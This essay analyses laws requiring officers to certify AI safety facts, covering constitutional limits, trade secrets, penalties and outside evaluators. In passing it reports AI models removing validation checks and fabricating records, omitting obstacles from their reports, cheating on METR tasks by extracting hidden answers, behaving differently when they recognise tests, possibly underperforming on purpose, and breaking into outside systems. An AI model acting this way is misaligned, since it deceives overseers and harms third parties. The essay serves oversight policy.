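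A legislature could avoid the self-incrimination question by barring the use of a signer's statement, or any evidence it leads to, against him in a criminal case. The state could then compel him to answer and still prosecute him if he lies. CIRCIA's protections for companies that report cyberattacks are similar, although they are meant to encourage reporting.

### Questions from agencies, and trade secrets

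An agency can demand information from a company without suspecting it of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and later demanded reports on their compliance. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority and not too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

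The FTC relied partly on section 6(b) in *Morton Salt*, so the case would be its best precedent for ordering AI developers to file annual reports on their safety tests. An order to list tests with their dates and results would easily meet the case's standard, but a demand for every log of every agent might not, given how costly OpenAI's search of its logs was. The salt producers did not raise compelled speech, so a developer could still make that argument.

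Trade secrets raise a different problem, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in the data were property, but that publishing them was a taking only if the company had reasonably expected secrecy. From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could require payment. After 1978 the law explicitly allowed some disclosure, and Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its products.

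*Monsanto* suggests that a state can demand almost anything as long as it is honest about what it will publish. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins, the Court refused to treat ordinary selling as a benefit that the government grants in exchange for property. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are "not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". California would presumably argue that a model able to help make a biological weapon is dangerous, as the pesticides in *Monsanto* were.

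Tobacco companies won a similar case in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required them to report each brand's ingredients to the state and allowed the state to publish the lists. In *Stolfi*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit rejected a broad challenge to Oregon's power to publish drug makers' trade secrets if the public interest required it. Companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and the state had never published any of them. If AI developers claimed trade secrets as freely in their certificates, the public would learn little even under a law that favoured disclosure.

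Confidential filing avoids most of the trade-secret problem. A company that reports its tests only to the state keeps its secrets from competitors, and it would have trouble showing a taking unless the state leaked or published them. xAI could hardly have brought its trade-secret claim if AB 2013 had required developers to file the summaries confidentially. Confidentiality does not resolve the compelled-speech objection, as California learned in *NetChoice*. It also makes a disclosure harder to defend as commercial speech, because that defense is strongest when the disclosure informs the public. A legislature could require developers to publish the list of tests and dates but file the methods and detailed results confidentially.

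### The Justice Department's task force

The federal government may also oppose these laws. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, including those that might force AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

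The Attorney General set up the order's task force in a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026, titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The order does not invalidate any state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the department has to sue and persuade a judge to block the law, without a preemption statute from Congress to rely on.

The first case concerned a Colorado law that requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Trump's order singled out only this state law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since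 the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it.

The Colorado case offers little guidance on certification. The Justice Department argued that Colorado had violated the right to equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A law that requires a company to state whether it ran a biology test has nothing to do with race or sex.

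The department would more likely argue that SB 53 or the RAISE Act compels speech or interferes with interstate commerce. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the commerce argument difficult. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. Several of the largest AI developers are headquartered in California, so the state has a better claim to ask what they do there than it had to regulate pig farms in Iowa.

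Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears to have faced a federal suit. A developer that stopped filing in California because of the executive order would still owe the state's penalties.

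## Which AI safety facts an officer could truthfully certify

Even a certificate that holds up in court is of little use unless the officer can find out whether it is true and somebody else can show when it is false. Statements about AI safety differ a lot in both respects. An officer might certify an event ("we ran the biology test on 3 March"), a measurement ("the model scored 41 percent"), compliance ("we followed our framework") or a judgement ("the remaining risk is acceptable").

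### Events

A statement about an event is false if the event did not happen, happened on another date, or involved a different version of the model. A regulator could prove this from logs, bills for computing time or the engineers' testimony. The officer can also check the statement easily. It is therefore fair to fine a company for a false statement that a careful officer would have caught, and to reserve prison for deliberate lies.

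Test records are less reliable when AI agents help run the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that the company's audits caught models removing validation checks that blocked them and making up replacement records without telling the user. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An officer could therefore rely on a clean record of a test that never finished, even though no person had lied. A careful officer would ask whether a human had looked at the raw output.

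Negative statements are much harder to certify than positive ones. Nobody can confirm that no AI agent broke into an outside system, because monitors miss some break-ins. An officer could still certify, for example, that the company searched certain logs on certain days and found two break-ins.

### Measurements, and three answers from one test

Someone can simply invent a number, but an accurate number can also mislead if the reader doesn't know how the company got it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

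- 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, which is METR's usual method (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours)
- about 71 hours if METR discarded them (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The interval around the middle one runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Yet an officer could truthfully certify any of the three as a result of the test. A company would choose the lowest if it wanted to stay below a danger threshold, or the highest if it wanted to impress customers.

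A measurement should therefore count as misleading if the company leaves out the scoring method or the other results it calculated. Anyone with the raw transcripts could rescore them and prove the omission. The law could require reasonable care, as with events, but would also have to cover half-truths, as SB 53 does.

### When the model recognises the test

AI models increasingly recognise safety tests, as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a truthfully reported score is hard to apply outside the test.

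In a study published on 3 November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from anonymised records of real coding work. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models remarked in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

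Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a model's success rate depended heavily on what it thought the test was for. The model succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where it guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 percent of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI, so the score was still useful for comparing models, though not for predicting how often one would misbehave.

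Anthropic's system card, or published safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimates how such awareness changes the model's behaviour.

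An outside experiment suggests that the change can be large, though the experimenter calls the work very tentative (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task. When the experimenter added a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks the models' suspicion makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

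An officer could honestly certify either 34 or 7 percent if he described the instructions the model received, but not simply that the model "cheats 7 percent of the time". Low scores on dangerous abilities need the same care, because a model might underperform on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned a model could do this to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring.

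### Compliance and judgement

A certificate of compliance is false if the company missed a step that its framework requires. An auditor with the framework and the logs could prove the certificate false if the framework specifies the step clearly. If the wording is ambiguous, the law could accept as a defence a reasonable reading that the company disclosed at the time, as OpenAI says it did in its dispute with the Midas Project. An officer who never asked whether the staff had taken the step should not have that defence.

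Even accurate compliance certificates can encourage box-ticking. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear regulation which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, serious safety problems persisted while companies followed formal procedures. The paper recommends that AI developers also document the trade-offs they make between risks, and why they make them.

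Judgements are the hardest claims to prove false, because no one could disprove a word like "sufficiently" or "low" by checking logs. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of the new models. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" when it released its 5.1 models, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

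Two informed people can also disagree about the same evidence. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Days later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it. METR's estimate also covered a newer internal model, which may explain part of the disagreement. If an Anthropic officer had certified the company's conclusion, Cotra's view would not have made the certificate false.

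Securities law offers a workable standard. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But it can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. For instance, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead them if it doesn't disclose that it never consulted a lawyer. An AI certification law could similarly penalise an officer for a judgement only if the officer did not hold it, while requiring reasonable care over the facts behind it: who decided, when, on what evidence, and whether anyone on the safety team disagreed.

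### What developers could report about internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of the risks from internal use but hardly specify what the summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list of questions in four categories.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
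|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and exceed them; scores on tests of AI research; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can see sudden jumps and how fast AI research is becoming automatic | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to go faster; some tests are burdensome to run |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction; how much of their effect on training an expert reviews | Shows where a mistake or sabotage could spread to later models | Reveals working methods; regulators may dislike how little humans supervise |
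| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; attempts to defeat them; scores for misalignment and test awareness | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Could help attackers, or the models themselves, get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; staff rules; which behaviours the company monitors and how it will respond; how often it reviews all this | Shows who is responsible and whether insiders could misuse a model | Embarrassment; less willingness to look for problems; companies may excuse themselves by citing weaker competitors |

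Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly.

They would start with the four items they consider most useful for the least trouble. The first is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how the expert reviews them. This is the easiest to certify, because a company can count changes and an auditor can sample them. The second is the company's safeguards. An officer can confirm that these exist, but not that they always work. The third is which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond. An officer can certify that there is a plan, but not that the company will follow it in an emergency. The last is how internal models "broadly"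 differ from public ones, which is a matter of judgement unless the regulator names the tests to compare.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic, since a record deters lying only if someone can later compare it with the facts.

Their definition of internal use might also miss the model that broke into Medicare, because OpenAI was still training and testing it. The definition covers models that do important work for the company, such as research or producing training data, even if customers can also use them.

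### A model certificate

A quarterly certificate that avoids most of these problems could fit on one page:

> This certificate covers every model that Example AI trained, tested or used from 1 January to 31 March 2027, including unreleased models. The company ran the tests in Annex A on the dates and model versions listed there. The annex gives each test's method and result, every alternative scoring the company calculated, and how often the model appeared to recognise the test. Annex B lists every test in the company's framework that it skipped or did not finish, every safeguard that failed or was off, and every unauthorised entry into an outside system that the company found. It also describes which logs the company searched, and how. I questioned the people responsible for these tests and searches, and each has signed for their own part in Annex C. I know of nothing that makes this certificate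 false or misleading. If the company learns that this certificate was wrong, or weakens a safeguard described in it, it will tell the regulator within five working days. The annexes are confidential. The company will publish this page, a list of the tests and their dates, and the number of entries in Annex B.

Clause 1 applies to models in training, so it would have covered the Medicare agent. It also covers the whole quarter, not only the day of signing.

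Clause 2, on method, would require a company with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol to report all three figures. The model version matters because a company may test one version and release another. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

Because clause 3 includes known failures, an honest officer could still sign the certificate after a bad quarter, much as banks can sign New York's acknowledgment form. The description of the search matters as much as the results. If OpenAI had filed a certificate like this in July 2026, an official who read a vague description of its log searches could have asked for a more detailed one. The clause depends on the framework, so a regulator would still have to set a minimum list of tests.

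Clause 4 states the basis of the signer's knowledge. It combines the lower-level certificates that executives collect under Sarbanes-Oxley with a duty to ask.

Corrections under clause 5 should be routine. For example, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later to clarify which tests it had built after training and to add that not observing failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The law should not punish a company for an honest mistake that it corrects promptly, because that would discourage corrections. It should still punish a false statement that the original signer knew was false, even if the company later corrects it.

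The confidential annexes in clause 6 keep methods from competitors and weaknesses from attackers. Publishing the number of entries in Annex B lets outsiders see whether there is something to ask about, but it also makes a company that searches thoroughly look worse than one that barely searches. So a regulator would need to say publicly which companies had searched well.

### When a lie pays

A simple sum shows how much the penalty matters. If *G* is what a company gains from a false certificate, *p* the chance that someone detects and proves it, and *F* the penalty, then lying pays whenever

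*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, and skips a test to release a model one week early. If the model raises that week's sales by about 2 percent, the company gains roughly $20 million. The table compares a penalty cap like California's, a daily penalty like the FRONTIER Act's for a lie that lasts 90 days, and the European maximum of 3 percent of turnover.

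| Penalty | Total | Expected cost with a 10 percent chance of detection | Chance of detection at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $1 million | $100,000 | None: lying pays even if detection is certain |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $9 million | About 22 percent |
| 3 percent of turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million | About 1.3 percent |

The $1 million cap is too low to deter this lie, however good the investigators are. The total owed under the daily penalty depends on how long the lie lasts. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would take 200 days to reach $20 million. The European penalty deters the lie even if detection is rare, but only if companies expect the Commission to impose a penalty near the maximum.

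The sum leaves out several costs of lying. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and a company that sells shares can face securities fraud claims. The officer may receive only a small part of the $20 million as a bonus, while a deliberate lie to a federal agency could send him to prison. That can deter him from lying even where the company would profit, unless he expects to lose his job for refusing to sign.

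The calculation also assumes that someone compares the gain from lying with the penalty. Many false certificates would come from people who did not check, and a higher penalty would deter them only if the law punishes carelessness. A heavy penalty may also discourage testing. And the calculation includes only what the company gains and pays. If the test it skipped would have prevented a catastrophe, even $1.5 billion could be far less than the harm, and a bankrupt company could not pay it.

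### Evaluators and insiders

The main argument for outside evaluators is that they raise the chance of detection. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic found its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations, and expect a market for verification to attract engineers and eventually let insurers price the risk. Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of verification.

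Evaluators can test whether a safeguard works, which an officer does not do by signing a certificate. Freedman and Hadfield draw a comparison with Boeing, which they say would not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. But the comparison supports their case less than they suggest. The FAA's training group reviewed the 737 MAX and still missed MCAS, because it depended on what Boeing told it.

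Evaluators of AI companies also depend on access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". When METR later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the evidence would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A confidential report to a regulator would avoid that trade-off.

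Money is a smaller obstacle. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its models. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine four claims, such as whether models have tried to subvert the company during internal use. At an assumed $500,000 a year per person, this work costs about $1 million, which is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue. But far fewer people can do this work than developers could afford to hire, and most of them work for the developers.

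Apollo's agreement also relies on something close to certification. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest. Evaluators and certificates therefore work better together, because a certificate gives an evaluator specific claims to check and the evaluator makes filing a false certificate riskier.

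Employees can often help prove what the signer of a certification knew. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his view that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that the deeper problem is their culture. A person in that job would know which results a company left out of a report and who made that decision.

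Clause 4 of the model certificate would increase the number of employees who would know if a certificate were false. If ten employees know, and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 26 percent, just enough to make the $20 million lie unprofitable under the daily penalty. The real chance could be lower, because employees who fear the same employer tend to stay silent together.

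Rewards could help overcome that fear. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. For a $90 million penalty, an employee would receive at least $9 million. Under California's cap, the penalty for a single false statement would be too small to qualify for a reward by the SEC's standard.
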